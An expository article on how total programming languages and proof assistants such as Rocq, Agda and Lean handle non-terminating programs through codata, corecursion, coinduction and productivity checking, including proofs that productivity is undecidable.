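# Coinduction and productivity: how total languages handle programs that must run forever

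## Total languages and programs that never stop

A total language is a programming language whose checker accepts only programs that have a result for every input and never get stuck computing without producing one. It checks each program before the program runs. Most everyday languages, including Python and C, are not total, so a programmer can write an infinite loop and discover it only when the program runs. The best-known total languages belong to proof assistants such as Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Agda and Lean, which check mathematical proofs that people write in them.

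Total languages require an ordinary function to terminate. A sorting function, for example, has to return the sorted list. But much software is useful only while it keeps running, such as a web server, a heating controller, or an AI agent that watches a mailbox for months. Total languages require these programs to be productive instead, which means they may run forever as long as the next output always arrives after finitely many steps.

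### Why proof assistants need totality

Rocq, Agda and Lean treat a proposition as a type and a proof as a program of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof then means checking that a program has the claimed type, but a program that loops forever can be given any type. *Library Cpdt.Coinductive*, a chapter of a textbook on Coq, gives the standard example. For any proposition P, one can define a function that takes a dummy argument, claims to return a proof of P, and only calls itself on the same argument. The types fit, since if the function returns a proof of P, then so does the call inside it. Applying the function once then counts as a proof of P, even if P is "0 = 1". The function never returns a proof, but a checker that looked only at types would still accept it. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive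 Definitions* compares such a definition to arguing that a proposition is true because it is true.

Rocq has a command that turns off its termination check. With the check off, *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) derives a proof of False from a one-line function. It derives a second contradiction from a function whose value at 1 equals that same value plus one. Rocq's consistency therefore depends on the check, which takes up about 1,000 lines of code. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in the 1990s, and several people have since extended, loosened and repaired it. As a result, Tan and Forster write, it has no exact abstract specification. In 2014 one developer had to tighten it because it allowed a refutation of propositional extensionality, the principle that two propositions which imply each other are equal. The fault mattered because mathematicians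 commonly assume this principle.

Totality also matters in practice because a proof assistant runs programs while it checks proofs. For example, it computes 2 + 2 to check that "2 + 2" and "4" are the same number. If programs could loop forever, the checker might never finish.

### Why a checker must refuse some good programs

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A checker that always gives an answer will therefore misjudge some programs, so a total language's checker must reject some programs that halt to avoid accepting any that don't. David Turner, who designed the functional language Miranda, stated the consequence as a theorem in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995). If all programs in a language terminate, some always-terminating programs cannot be written in it, including the language's own interpreter.

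The argument is short enough to give in full. Take all the accepted programs that turn a number into a number and list them as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. A machine can produce this list, because it can go through every possible text in order and ask the checker about each one. Now define

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

Computing d(n) means finding the n-th program on the list, running it on n and adding one. This always finishes, because the checker accepts only programs that terminate. But d differs from every pₙ at input n, so it is not on the list, and the checker rejects a program that always terminates. A better checker that accepts d has a longer list, and the same construction gives a new d outside it. The argument also shows that a total language cannot define its own interpreter, because a language that could run any of its own programs pₙ on any input could also define d.

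The refusals that programmers meet in practice have little to do with this construction. Merge sort splits a list in two, sorts the halves and merges them. It terminates because the halves are shorter than the whole, but *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec*, from the same textbook, shows that Coq rejects the obvious definition. Coq requires a recursive call to act on a piece taken directly out of the input, and the half-list is the output of another function. The Lean Language Reference has a smaller example, a function that counts down from n to zero, in three versions that compute the same thing. Lean accepts the version that takes n apart by pattern matching. It also accepts the one that tests whether `n = 0` and subtracts one, but it fails to find a termination proof when the test is written `n == 0`.

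A programmer whose function fails the automatic test can usually prove termination by hand, for instance by naming a quantity that shrinks at each call. The language can then accept more programs, but still not every program that terminates. Conor McBride points out in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* that in any total language one can state true termination claims that the language cannot prove, such as the claim that its own evaluator terminates.

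Turner thought a working programmer would lose very little in a total language. The rule he proposed was stricter than Lean's, since it allowed recursion only on a component of the input and had no place for hand-written termination proofs. Even so, by a result of Kurt Gödel's, it covers every function that can be proved total in first-order arithmetic. Turner reckoned that around 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already fit the rule, and that most of the others would fit after some recoding. Quicksort does not fit, for example, but a tree-based sort that makes the same comparisons does. The 80% is his impression, and he gives no sample to support it. He admitted that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was hard to express naturally. As a last resort, he suggested giving the function an extra argument that starts at an upper bound on the running time and goes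 down by one at each call.

### The operating-system objection

Such a counter doesn't help with a program that has no upper bound on its running time because it is meant to run forever. Turner listed this among the obvious disadvantages of his own proposal: "If all programs terminate, how do we write an operating system?" Lean's designers remark that infinite loops usually indicate mistakes, which is fair for mathematical functions but wrong for a server. Lean does let a programmer mark a function as `partial`, which allows it to loop forever, but Lean's logic then treats the function as opaque. The program compiles and runs, but almost nothing can be proved about its behaviour, which is what is worth proving for a server that people depend on.

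Turner's answer was to allow infinite objects but keep them separate from finite data. Data are finite values built by constructors, such as numbers, finite lists and trees. Codata are possibly infinite values that a program can observe one layer at a time. The simplest example is a stream, which consists of a first element and another stream. On this view, an operating system is a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Recursion on data must move to smaller parts of the input with each call. Corecursion, its counterpart for codata, must build up the output, and Turner's rule was that a definition must produce a layer of the result before it refers to itself. The rule allows a stream of ones defined as 1 followed by the stream itself, but not a stream defined only as equal to itself, because that definition never produces a first element.

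Turner kept non-termination out by counting an expression as finished once it has produced its outermost layer, even if parts inside it remain unevaluated. Computing the operating system's first response therefore terminates, as does computing the second, and the system runs forever only because someone keeps requesting more responses.

Data and codata have to be kept strictly separate. *Data and Codata*, a blog post for programmers, compares two functions on a list of numbers. One adds up the whole list, so it never returns anything if the list is infinite. The other gives the running total after each number, so it keeps producing results even on an infinite list. A total language can include both functions if its types allow codata in the second but not the first. Turner made the same distinction in *Total Functional Programming*, nine years after his first proposal, and the approach is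 still known by that name.

In a total language, rewriting the sieve of Eratosthenes, a classic program that generates the primes one after another, required coding in a bound on the gap between each prime and the next. Turner also said that his rule for corecursion might be too restrictive.

McBride answered this objection in July 2007 on a mailing list for Haskell users. He wrote that people had "gotcha'ed" him many times with the operating system that isn't supposed to terminate, but that "an operating system is supposed to remain responsive." Users complain that a frozen machine has stopped responding, and a total language can rule that out. Hogg (2007) quoted the message in *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded* and asked how waiting for input fits in.

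In the same thread, McBride (2007) replied with a type he called Punter. A Punter is a question paired with a function that takes any answer and returns another Punter. The function represents waiting, because it computes nothing until it receives an answer. The type then requires it to produce a new question. McBride then wrote a short program that connects a Punter to an expert and produces an endless stream of question-and-answer pairs.

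McBride's type rules out a deadlock that Turner's rule allows. Under Turner's rule, a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses may look at two requests before it gives its first response. If the client waits for that response before sending a second request, both will wait forever. McBride's type requires each answer received to lead to an output before the next answer can come in.

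### A counting server

A very small program is enough to test these ideas. A counting server replies to each request with the number of requests it has received so far. It stores one number, which starts at zero. When a request arrives, the server adds one, sends the new number as its reply and waits for the next request. The replies are 1, 2, 3 and so on, without end.

If the counting server is treated as an ordinary recursive function, a termination checker correctly rejects it, because nothing in it shrinks and the one number it keeps gets larger each time. In McBride's reading, the server is a function that takes a request and returns a reply together with another counting server whose number is one higher. Its reference to itself is inside a result that already contains the reply, which is all that Turner's rule requires.

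Now suppose somebody alters the server so that on its fourth request it starts searching for an even number that is also odd. From outside, it then looks like a healthy server that is receiving no requests, because neither sends anything. But the healthy server is waiting for a request, while the altered one has received a request that it will never answer.

### Programs by untrusted authors

The distinction between waiting and being stuck matters more when nobody has a good reason to trust the program's author. A gatekeeper is a trusted checker that runs an AI-written program only after verifying it. Proof assistants already check proofs without relying on trust in the author. Rocq applies the same checks whether a proof comes from a professor, a careless student or an unreliable language model. If a gatekeeper could do as much for programs, people could use code from an AI system without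 first deciding whether the system is competent or honest. They would still have to trust the gatekeeper, which could itself have flaws, as Rocq did before its 2014 repair.

A gatekeeper's usefulness depends on its checkable fragment, the set of programs that a given automatic checker accepts. The argument about d shows that the fragment always leaves some programs out, and merge sort shows that these can include programs people want. An AI author, like a human one, can often rewrite a rejected program until it passes. But a gatekeeper that admits only terminating programs will reject the counting server however it is rewritten, along with every other server, controller and long-lived agent. A gatekeeper is useful for such programs only if its fragment can include them and authors can write them without too much awkwardness.

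Computer scientists divide the requirements on a running program into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "The server never sends a wrong count" is a safety property. If the server violates it, a record of the run up to the moment it sends the wrong count proves the violation. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it, because the reply might still be on its way. Testing can therefore detect violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties.

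With a one-second deadline, the requirement that every request get a reply becomes a safety property, because a violation can be observed after one second without a reply. Productivity has no deadline. It requires that the next reply take finitely many steps, whether ten or ten billion, and puts no condition on what the reply contains, so a server that answers 7 to every request is productive.

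## Codata, corecursion and coinduction

Codata provide a mathematical definition of a server, and coinduction is a proof method for things that never end. With both, we can prove that a server counts correctly, and not only that it keeps answering.

### Two solutions of one equation

Programmers can define a type by an equation. A list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list:

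List = 1 + Number × List.

The 1 stands for the single possibility "empty", the plus sign for a choice, and the multiplication sign for a pair. Mathematicians call a set that satisfies such an equation a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives back the same set.

The list equation has several fixed points. Starting with no lists and repeatedly applying the right-hand side produces the least one. The first round gives the empty list, the second adds the lists of length one, the third adds those of length two, and so on. Every finite list appears after some number of rounds, but an infinite one never does. The greatest fixed point also contains the infinite sequences, because an infinite sequence is also a number followed by another sequence. Data are the members of a least fixed point, and codata are the members of a greatest one. *Universal coalgebra* (Rutten, 2000)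 opens with this pair of types, described as the finite words over an alphabet and the finite and infinite words together.

A stream has no empty form, so its equation is shorter:

Stream = Number × Stream.

Here the first round needs a stream to pair with a number, and there aren't any yet, so the result is empty in that round and every later one. The least fixed point therefore has no members, while the greatest contains every infinite sequence of numbers, so streams are useful only as codata.

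The same choice arises for properties. *Appendix*, a file of Coq proofs that compares inductive and coinductive definitions, adds a number ∞ to the natural numbers, with ∞ + 1 = ∞. It gives two rules for being even: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. If the rules define the least property that fits them, the even numbers are 0, 2, 4 and so on. If they define the greatest such property, ∞ is even too, because ∞ = ∞ + 2 and the second rule can derive "∞ is even" from itself.

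The least and greatest solutions each have a proof method. For any set P of numbers, let Φ(P) be the set that contains 0 and n + 2 for every n in P. The least solution is the smallest set P with Φ(P) ⊆ P. So if 0 has some property, and n + 2 has it whenever n does, then every member of the least solution has it. This is ordinary induction. The greatest solution is the largest set P with P ⊆ Φ(P). To show that a number belongs to it, it is enough to find a set that contains the number and in which every member is either 0 or two more than some member. For ∞, the set {∞} works because ∞ = ∞ + 2. This is the simplest form of coinduction. Rutten derives both methods from Tarski's fixed-point theorem.

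### Recursion takes input apart and corecursion builds output

A recursive definition of the sum of a list answers two questions about the input: what is the sum of the empty list, and what is the sum of a number followed by a shorter list? A corecursive definition of a stream answers two questions about the output: what is its first element, and what is the rest? Downen and Ariola (2021), in *Classical (Co)Recursion*, teach the two techniques side by side on this principle. One of their examples, written in Agda, is the stream that starts with x and applies a function f over and over:

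head(repeat(f, x)) = x

tail(repeat(f, x)) = repeat(f, f(x)).

If x is 0 and f adds one, the stream is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The argument grows at each step, as the counting server's number does, and this growth is harmless for the same reason.

In this definition the stored value is also the element that an observer sees. Downen and Ariola generalise it by keeping a hidden value, the seed. One function computes the visible element from the seed, and another computes the next seed. The seed can hold far more information than any single element. For a stream of running totals, for instance, it can be the total so far together with the unread part of the input stream.

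Abel, Pientka and colleagues, in *Copatterns*, give a name to the left-hand sides of equations like these. An ordinary pattern distinguishes cases by the form of the input, such as zero or a larger number. A copattern distinguishes cases by the observation that someone makes of the output, such as asking for the head or the tail. One definition can use both. Their example counts down from some number N to 0 and then starts again:

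head(cycle(x)) = x

tail(cycle(0)) = cycle(N)

tail(cycle(x + 1)) = cycle(x).

A checker can confirm that the equations cover every possible observation, much as it confirms that a function on lists covers both empty and non-empty lists.

### The counting server as codata

McBride's reading of a server, as a function from a request to a reply and another server, gives an equation of the same kind:

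Server = Request → Reply × Server.

The least solution is empty, as it was for streams. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) gives the general reason: the paper notes that the least solution is empty whenever the right-hand side yields nothing when one puts the empty set into it. As long as at least one request is possible, this holds for servers, because a server would have to return another server and there is none. The greatest solution contains all the servers one could want, including the counting server from the previous section. Its definition needs two equations. Here count(n) is the server that has already received n requests, and r is any request:

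reply(count(n), r) = n + 1

next(count(n), r) = count(n + 1).

A new counting server starts as count(0). The request appears on the left-hand side because Abel and colleagues also treat functions as codata. We can observe a function only by applying it to an argument, so sending a request is an observation.

*Codatatypes and comatching*, from the documentation of the experimental proof assistant Narya, compares a codata type to an interface in an object-oriented language, which lists the methods that an object must offer. A corecursive definition is then like an object that implements the interface and does nothing until someone calls one of its methods. Its parameters are like the object's private variables, such as n in the counting server.

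### Every machine has exactly one behaviour

Programmers often describe a server as a machine with a set of states and a function that takes a state and a request and returns a reply and a new state. The starting state determines how the machine will reply to any sequence of requests, so each state corresponds to exactly one member of the type Server.

Mathematicians call a set of states together with such a function a coalgebra. *Coinduction, observationally*, a blog post, describes it as a kit that is sufficient to handle one interaction and that leaves the right kit for the next. The type Server with its own observations is a coalgebra too, and it is the final one. This means that for every set X and every function

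c : X → (Request → Reply × X)

there is exactly one function h : X → Server with the following property. Whenever c(x)(r) = (a, x′),

reply(h(x), r) = a and next(h(x), r) = h(x′).

For the counting server, X is the set of natural numbers, c(n)(r) is the pair (n + 1, n + 1), and h is the function count.

Only one such h exists because the equations fix the reply to the first request and the state that follows it, which fixes the reply to the second request, and so on. *Bisimilar States in Uncertain Structures* (2023) uses this to describe each member of the final coalgebra as a table that assigns a reply to every non-empty finite sequence of requests. The table for count(0) assigns to each sequence its length. In ordinary set theory, some of these tables are too irregular for any program to compute, so the servers that people can write make up only part of the type.

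*Bisimilarity of Open Terms in Stream GSOS* (2018) describes the same type as a set of causal functions from request streams to reply streams, meaning that the first n replies depend only on the first n requests. The deadlocking server that Turner's rule allows is not causal, so no member of the type behaves like it. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) applies the same result to circuits with memory, where the function h maps each start state to the function that turns the circuit's input streams into its output streams.

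Because h exists, a programmer can define a server by giving only a machine, and because h is unique, they can prove two servers equal by showing that both satisfy the same equations. nLab's *From Jacobs and Rutten A Tutorial on (Co)Algebras and (Co)Induction* makes the same distinction for data, where existence permits definition by induction and uniqueness permits proof by induction.

### Proof by coinduction

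The proof method rests on bisimulations. A bisimulation between servers is a relation R such that, whenever R relates s to t, two things hold for every request r:

- reply(s, r) = reply(t, r)
- R relates next(s, r) to next(t, r).

By the coinduction principle, if some bisimulation R relates s to t, then s = t. To see why, suppose both servers receive the same requests. Their replies to the first request agree, and R relates the two servers that remain, so their replies to the second request also agree, and so on through any finite sequence of requests. The two servers therefore have the same table of replies, and servers with the same table are the same member of the type.

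As an example, take a second counting server that stores no number. Instead it keeps a log of all the requests it has received, and it replies with the length of the log. Write l·r for the log l with the request r added at the end. The definition is

reply(log(l), r) = length(l·r)

next(log(l), r) = log(l·r).

A new server of this kind is log(empty). The claim is that count(0) = log(empty).

Let R relate count(n) to log(l) whenever n = length(l). R relates count(0) to log(empty), because the empty log has length 0. A relation containing only this pair would fail, because after one request the servers are count(1) and log(r), and it doesn't contain that pair. Now take any pair that R relates and any request r.

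The replies agree, because count(n) replies n + 1, and log(l) replies length(l·r), which is length(l) + 1 and so also n + 1.

The continuations are count(n + 1) and log(l·r). Since length(l·r) = n + 1, R relates them.

So R is a bisimulation, and count(0) = log(empty). This completes the proof that the two servers give the same replies to every possible sequence of requests. They may still differ in ways that the type doesn't let anyone observe, such as memory use. The log grows with every request, while count stores a single number.

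Most of the work in such a proof is finding the relation. Lecture notes from Radboud University contain an example for two machines that both output the letter a forever, one cycling through three states and the other through two. The construction starts with the pair of initial states and adds each successive pair until no new ones appear, which gives six pairs. This procedure would never end for the two counting servers, so their proof needs a general description of the pairs, namely that the number equals the length of the log.

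Some proofs about streams are short. Kurz's *Coinduction* shows that splitting a stream x into the elements at even positions and those at odd positions, then interleaving the two halves, gives x back. The proof uses the relation that pairs zip(even(x), odd(x)) with x, for every stream x. Both streams have the same first element. The tail of the interleaved stream is zip(odd(x), tail(even(x))), which by definition equals zip(even(tail(x)), odd(tail(x))). The relation pairs this stream with tail(x), as required.

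A variant of the method proves that a single server always behaves well. It uses a set of servers instead of a relation, and requires each member to reply acceptably and continue as a server in the set. For example, the set of all count(n) can be used to prove that the counting server never replies with 0, because each member replies with n + 1, which is not 0, and continues as count(n + 1). "Never replies with 0" is a safety property, and the set is what programmers call an invariant.

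Bisimulation predates its use in proof assistants. According to Petrişan's *Basics of (co)algebras* (2025), David Park and Robin Milner invented it to define when two concurrent processes behave alike, and Peter Aczel and Nax Mendler later generalised it to all coalgebras.

### Why coinduction has no base case

A proof by induction that all natural numbers have some property starts with 0. The proof that the two counting servers are equal has no such starting point. It assumes that R relates two servers and then shows that R relates their continuations, so a reader who knows only induction may suspect that it is circular.

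The proof is not circular because the replies must agree at every step. Suppose the log server gave a wrong reply to its millionth request. Any bisimulation relating it to count(0) would also have to relate the two servers that remain after 999,999 requests, but their next replies differ, so no such bisimulation exists. Induction proves something about an object from the smaller parts it was built from. Coinduction never reaches a smallest part, because every server continues as another server, but it checks one observation before moving on to the continuation.

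According to the Rocq Prover manual, Rocq derives no induction principle when a user declares a codata type, because induction principles make sense only for inductive types. Rutten contrasts induction with coinduction in terms of relations. Induction on the natural numbers amounts to the claim that a relation holds between every number and itself if it holds between 0 and 0 and still holds after one adds 1 to both sides. Coinduction amounts to the claim that a bisimulation never holds between two different things, so it shows that a relation is small enough, whereas induction shows that a relation is large enough.

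Rutten also proves by coinduction, "just for the fun of it", that addition is commutative, m + n = n + m, on the natural numbers together with ∞. The result is unsurprising, but the proof covers ∞ as well as the finite numbers. Ordinary induction alone cannot do this, because repeatedly adding 1 to 0 never reaches ∞.

### Codata with constructors

Rocq originally treated codata much like data, which seems natural because both kinds of type come from equations of the same form. A programmer built a stream with a constructor that puts a number in front of a stream, and took it apart by pattern matching. This treatment breaks subject reduction, the guarantee that a program keeps its type as it computes. A correct proof can therefore compute to something that the checker no longer accepts as a proof of the same theorem.

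Abel and colleagues go through the standard counterexample, by Nicolas Oury. It uses a type U with a single constructor, in, which takes a member of U and returns another. The equation u = in(u) then defines u as an endless nest of constructors.

1. Define a function force that matches its argument as in(y) and returns in(y). It removes the outermost constructor and puts it back.
2. Prove that x = force(x) for every x in U. The proof matches x as in(y). In that case force(in(y)) computes to in(y), both sides are the same, and the proof is refl, the basic proof that a thing equals itself.
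3. Apply this proof to u. Since force(u) computes to in(u), the result is a proof of u = in(u).
4. Compute that proof. The match makes Rocq unfold u once, to in(u), and the result is refl.
5. Ask Rocq to accept refl as a proof of u = in(u). It refuses.

Rocq refuses because refl proves an equation only if both sides are the same after computation. Rocq unfolds u only when a match needs its outermost constructor, since otherwise it could go on unfolding u forever. Without a match, u and in(u) remain two different expressions. Danielsson (2008) reported the same fault in an early version of Agda's codata in *Codata oddity*, also using a program of Oury's. According to McBride's *Let's See How Things Unfold*, Eduardo Giménez, who designed Coq's treatment of coinduction, had already given a counterexample in his 1996 doctoral thesis. Altenkirch (2008) also credited Giménez in *Coinductive types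 and type preservation*, while the mailing lists were discussing Oury's program.

The counterexample doesn't prove anything false. The equation u = in(u) is true in the sense that the two sides behave alike, and according to the Rocq Prover manual, it is consistent to assume that codata with the same behaviour are equal. But the counterexample does make the checker less reliable as a tool, because replacing a proof by its own result can make the checker reject a file it accepted before.

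An obvious fix is to let the checker unfold u whenever it compares two expressions. McBride (2008), in *no quick cofix*, tried this in a type checker of about 300 lines and reported that "the news seems bad". In *Let's See How Things Unfold* he concludes that no comparison that includes unfolding can always reach an answer. *Coinduction, corecursion, copatterns* traces the problem to an implicit assumption in constructor-style codata that things with the same behaviour are equal. No algorithm can decide this kind of equality. For example, a stream can run a machine and output 0 for each step until the machine halts, and 1 from then on. This stream behaves the same as the stream of zeros exactly if the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any two streams behave the same would solve Turing's halting problem.

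### Codata by observation

Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the constructor as the way into the type. In their version, U has one observation, out, which returns the next member of U. The function in and the value u are then ordinary definitions:

out(in(y)) = y

out(u) = u.

A program can no longer match x as in(y), so the proof in step 2 isn't available. It can only compute out(x). The theory also needs no rule for when to unfold u, because u computes only when a program applies out to it.

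This also helps with definitions that refer to themselves in more complicated ways. The Fibonacci stream starts with 0 and 1, and each later element is the sum of the two before it. A common constructor-style definition says that the stream is 0, then 1, then the sum, element by element, of the stream and its own tail. Abel and colleagues point out that Coq's habit of unfolding only on demand doesn't tame this definition, because the tail appears inside its own unfolding and the computation never stops. With copatterns, the definition has three equations:

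head(fib) = 0

head(tail(fib)) = 1

tail(tail(fib)) = the element-by-element sum of fib and tail(fib).

Neither fib nor tail(fib) computes anything by itself, because the equations apply only when a program makes one of the three observations on their left-hand sides.

Rocq has supported observation-style codata since version 8.5, under the name negative coinductive types, and its manual has recommended them over the constructor style since version 8.9. Agda lets programmers declare a type like Stream as a coinductive record whose fields are the observations. Server also fits this style, with reply and next as its observations, and the counting server's two equations above are written this way.

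The drawback is a weaker notion of equality. According to the Rocq Prover manual, a user can no longer prove that a stream equals the stream built from its own head and tail. A coinductive proof in Rocq instead establishes a separate relation, EqSt, which holds between two streams if their heads are equal and their tails are also related by EqSt. EqSt is itself a codata type, so a proof that two streams are related is an infinite object. The user defines this proof by corecursion, and it must pass Rocq's guardedness check like any other corecursive program. Similarly, Rocq would accept the proof that the two counting servers behave alike, but that proof wouldn't establish that they are equal.

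To replace one server with the other inside a larger proof, a user can add an axiom stating that related streams, or related servers, are equal. The axiom is consistent but has no computation rule, so a program that depends on it can get stuck when it runs. McBride proposes instead to change the type theory so that its built-in equality on codata is bisimulation. In his design, every corecursive program equals its own unfolding, and programmers regain the case analysis that Coq offered without losing type preservation.

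## Productivity, and why no checker can decide it exactly

Every corecursive definition in the previous section produces some output before it refers to itself. That form keeps a program responsive, but some programs stay responsive without it. A definition is productive if it stays responsive, whatever its form, and no algorithm can always tell whether a definition is productive.

### The definition and some test cases

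Write x : s for the stream that starts with x and continues as s. *Stream Productivity by Outermost Termination* (2010) gives the usual definition. An expression t is productive if, for every number n, finitely many steps of evaluation can turn it into

u₁ : u₂ : … : uₙ : t′

where u₁ to uₙ are the first n elements and t′ is an expression for the rest. For a server, the condition is that any finite sequence of requests gets all its replies after finitely many steps. The altered counting server, which begins a hopeless search on its fourth request, fails this condition at n = 4. Endrullis, Grabmayer and colleagues (2008), in *Productivity of Stream Definitions*, trace the idea to Edsger Dijkstra and credit Sijtsma with the pioneering work on it.

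A stream of alternating bits passes easily:

toggle = 1 : 0 : toggle.

Each unfolding produces two more elements, so any finite number of elements takes finitely many unfoldings. The definition s = s, which Turner's rule forbids, is not productive. Every stream satisfies that equation, and *Coco* (2026), which is about corecursion in Rocq, calls it ill-formed because it doesn't single out one stream. *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages* (Danielsson, 2010) gives a less obvious example, bad = tail(0 : bad). This definition puts an element in front of the self-reference, but tail removes it, so bad unfolds to bad.

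Sometimes only the order of two arguments matters. Clouston, Bizjak and colleagues (2016), in *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus*, use a function that interleaves two streams, taking the first element from its first argument. Their stream

paperfolds = interleave(toggle, paperfolds)

lists the left and right creases in a strip of paper that someone has folded repeatedly in the same direction. It is productive, because its first element comes from toggle, and by the time it needs an element of itself, that element exists. With the arguments swapped, the stream needs its own first element in order to compute its first element, and it produces nothing.

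A filter goes through a stream and keeps only the elements with some property. Keeping the even numbers from 0, 1, 2 and so on is productive, because another even number always follows. Keeping the numbers greater than 1 from toggle is not productive, because the filter searches forever. The filter's code is the same in both cases, so whether it is productive depends on the stream and the property. Danielsson notes that Agda rejects the usual definition of the filter. According to *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq* (2008), an early formalisation of the sieve of Eratosthenes in Coq worked around a similar difficulty by defining the filter using a special predicate.

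### Streams that encode open problems

Zantema and Raffelsieper, in *Proving Productivity in Infinite Data Structures*, filter the stream of primes and keep each prime that is exactly two more than the prime before it. The result starts 5, 7, 13, 19, 31. Each element marks a pair of twin primes, so the stream is productive exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs. Number theorists conjecture that there are, but nobody has proved it. The program is only a few lines long, but however long it runs, the pairs it finds don't show that another exists.

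The difficulty doesn't depend on the filter. Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks (2009), in *Complexity of Fractran and Productivity*, give a stream in which every element is the same symbol, •:

collatz = • : zip(collatz, mod₆(tail⁹(collatz))).

Here zip takes elements alternately from two streams, tail⁹ drops the first nine elements, and mod₆ keeps every sixth element, beginning with the first. Positions are numbered from 1, and position 1 holds •. By this definition, the element at an even position m is a copy of the one at m/2, and the element at an odd position m above 1 is a copy of the one at 3m + 1. To find the element at position 3, a computer therefore visits positions 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, where it finds •.

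The Collatz conjecture is that this procedure, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd m by 3m + 1, always leads to 1. The stream is productive if and only if the conjecture is true.

### Why productivity is harder than halting

These examples show only that some productivity questions are hard. To prove that no algorithm can answer every productivity question, Endrullis and colleagues translate questions about Turing machines into questions about streams. Slightly simplified, the proof runs as follows.

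1. Take any machine M that accepts a number as input. Define a stream go(n) that first runs M on input n. If M halts, the stream outputs 0 and continues as go(n + 1).
2. Suppose M halts on every input. Then go(0) outputs its first element after the run on 0, its second after the run on 1, and so on. Each run is finite, so go(0) is productive.
3. Suppose M fails to halt on some input, and let k be the smallest one. Then go(0) outputs k elements and runs M on k for ever, so it isn't productive.
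4. So go(0) is productive exactly if M halts on every input. An algorithm that decided productivity would also decide whether an arbitrary machine halts on every input.

No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts on all inputs. Given a machine and an input, we can build a second machine that ignores its own input and runs the first machine on the given one. The second machine halts on all inputs exactly if the first halts on the given input, so such an algorithm would solve Turing's halting problem.

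The proof shows more than undecidability. Logicians classify questions by the quantifiers they contain, "for every" and "there is". Whether M halts on input 5 takes one quantifier, since it asks whether there is a number n such that M stops within n steps. Productivity takes two, since it requires that for every depth d there is a number n such that n steps of evaluation produce the first d elements. In both cases a computer can check the final condition once it has the numbers. Questions that put "for every" and then "there is" in front of such a condition make up the class Π⁰₂. The Π means that "for every" comes first, the 2 counts the alternating quantifiers, and the 0 means that they range over numbers.

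Endrullis and colleagues prove that productivity is Π⁰₂-complete for any computable evaluation order. This means that productivity belongs to the class Π⁰₂ and that every other question in the class can be translated mechanically into a question about productivity.

The extra quantifier makes productivity strictly harder to decide than halting. If a program halts, running it for long enough proves that it does. But no finite run proves that a program is productive, because the next element might never come, and since productivity is a liveness property, no finite run proves the opposite either. Even an oracle that correctly answers every question about halting would not be enough to decide productivity. One could ask it whether a given stream ever reaches one element, then two, then three. For an unproductive stream the answer would eventually be "no", but for a productive stream the questions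 would never end. No other way of using the oracle avoids this, because machines equipped with it have their own halting problem. By Turing's argument they can't solve it, and it reduces to the question of whether a stream fails to be productive.

### Simple streams are no easier

Productivity remains Π⁰₂-complete even without a Turing machine like the one inside go. Endrullis and colleagues prove this for streams with one possible element, •, and a handful of functions like those in the Collatz example. Their proof uses Fractran, a programming language invented by the mathematician John Conway. A Fractran program is a list of fractions. It starts from a whole number and repeatedly multiplies by the first fraction in the list that gives another whole number, halting when none does. One of Conway's programs, with 14 fractions, starts at 2 and goes to 15, 825, 725 and so on. The later powers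 of 2 it reaches begin 2², 2³, 2⁵, 2⁷, 2¹¹, with the primes as exponents.

The proof encodes the state and tape of a Turing machine as the exponents of prime factors in a single number, so that Fractran can imitate any machine. It then turns each Fractran program into a stream, as with Collatz. The element at position m copies the element at the position that one step of the program gives from m, or is • if the program halts at m. The stream is productive exactly when the program halts on every starting number. The construction never calculates with the elements.

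Productivity is even harder to decide in a language where evaluation can make choices. Suppose a definition may either output 0 and repeat, or enter an empty loop. Whether it counts as productive depends on whether every fair sequence of choices must give a complete stream or whether one is enough. Endrullis and colleagues show that both versions need a quantifier over infinite sequences of steps, which puts them beyond every class built from quantifiers over numbers. When the rules never conflict, as in most functional programs, the versions agree.

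Equality of two streams is easier to check when both are known to be productive, but it is still undecidable. Roşu proved in 2006 that equality of streams is Π⁰₂-complete, but *Automatic Sequences and Zip-Specifications* (2012) argues that his proof depends on definitions that aren't productive. If both definitions are productive, a computer can compare the streams element by element and will find any difference. Equality can then be stated with a single "for every", like the claim that a machine never halts. The same paper shows that deciding equality is as hard as any question of that form, even for a restricted class of streams.

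### Formats in which counting is enough

Productivity becomes decidable if a language limits how programmers write streams. The method in *Productivity of Stream Definitions* counts stream elements and ignores their values. For each function, it computes how many output elements the function can produce from the first n input elements. For example, tail produces n − 1, and even, which keeps every other element beginning with the first, produces half of n, rounded up. Putting an element in front of a stream adds one to the count.

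A recursive definition then becomes a function that takes the number of stream elements already available, n, and returns the number the right-hand side delivers. The definition is productive if applying this function repeatedly, starting from n = 0, gives counts that grow without limit.

| Definition | Elements delivered, given n | Count, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| toggle = 1 : 0 : toggle | n + 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
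| bad = tail(0 : bad) | n | 0, 0, 0, … |
| J = 0 : 1 : even(J) | 2 + n/2, rounded up | 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, … |
| M = 0 : zip(inv(even(M)), tail(M)) | at least n + 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, … |

The stream J shows that producing a few elements doesn't make a stream productive. It delivers 0, 1, 0, 0 and then stops, because its fifth element is defined as itself. The stream M is the Thue–Morse sequence, a well-known sequence of bits, and inv swaps 0 and 1. Earlier tests, including one by Telford and Turner, relied on a function's output staying a fixed number of elements ahead of or behind its input. They couldn't show that M is productive, because the output of even falls further and further behind its input.

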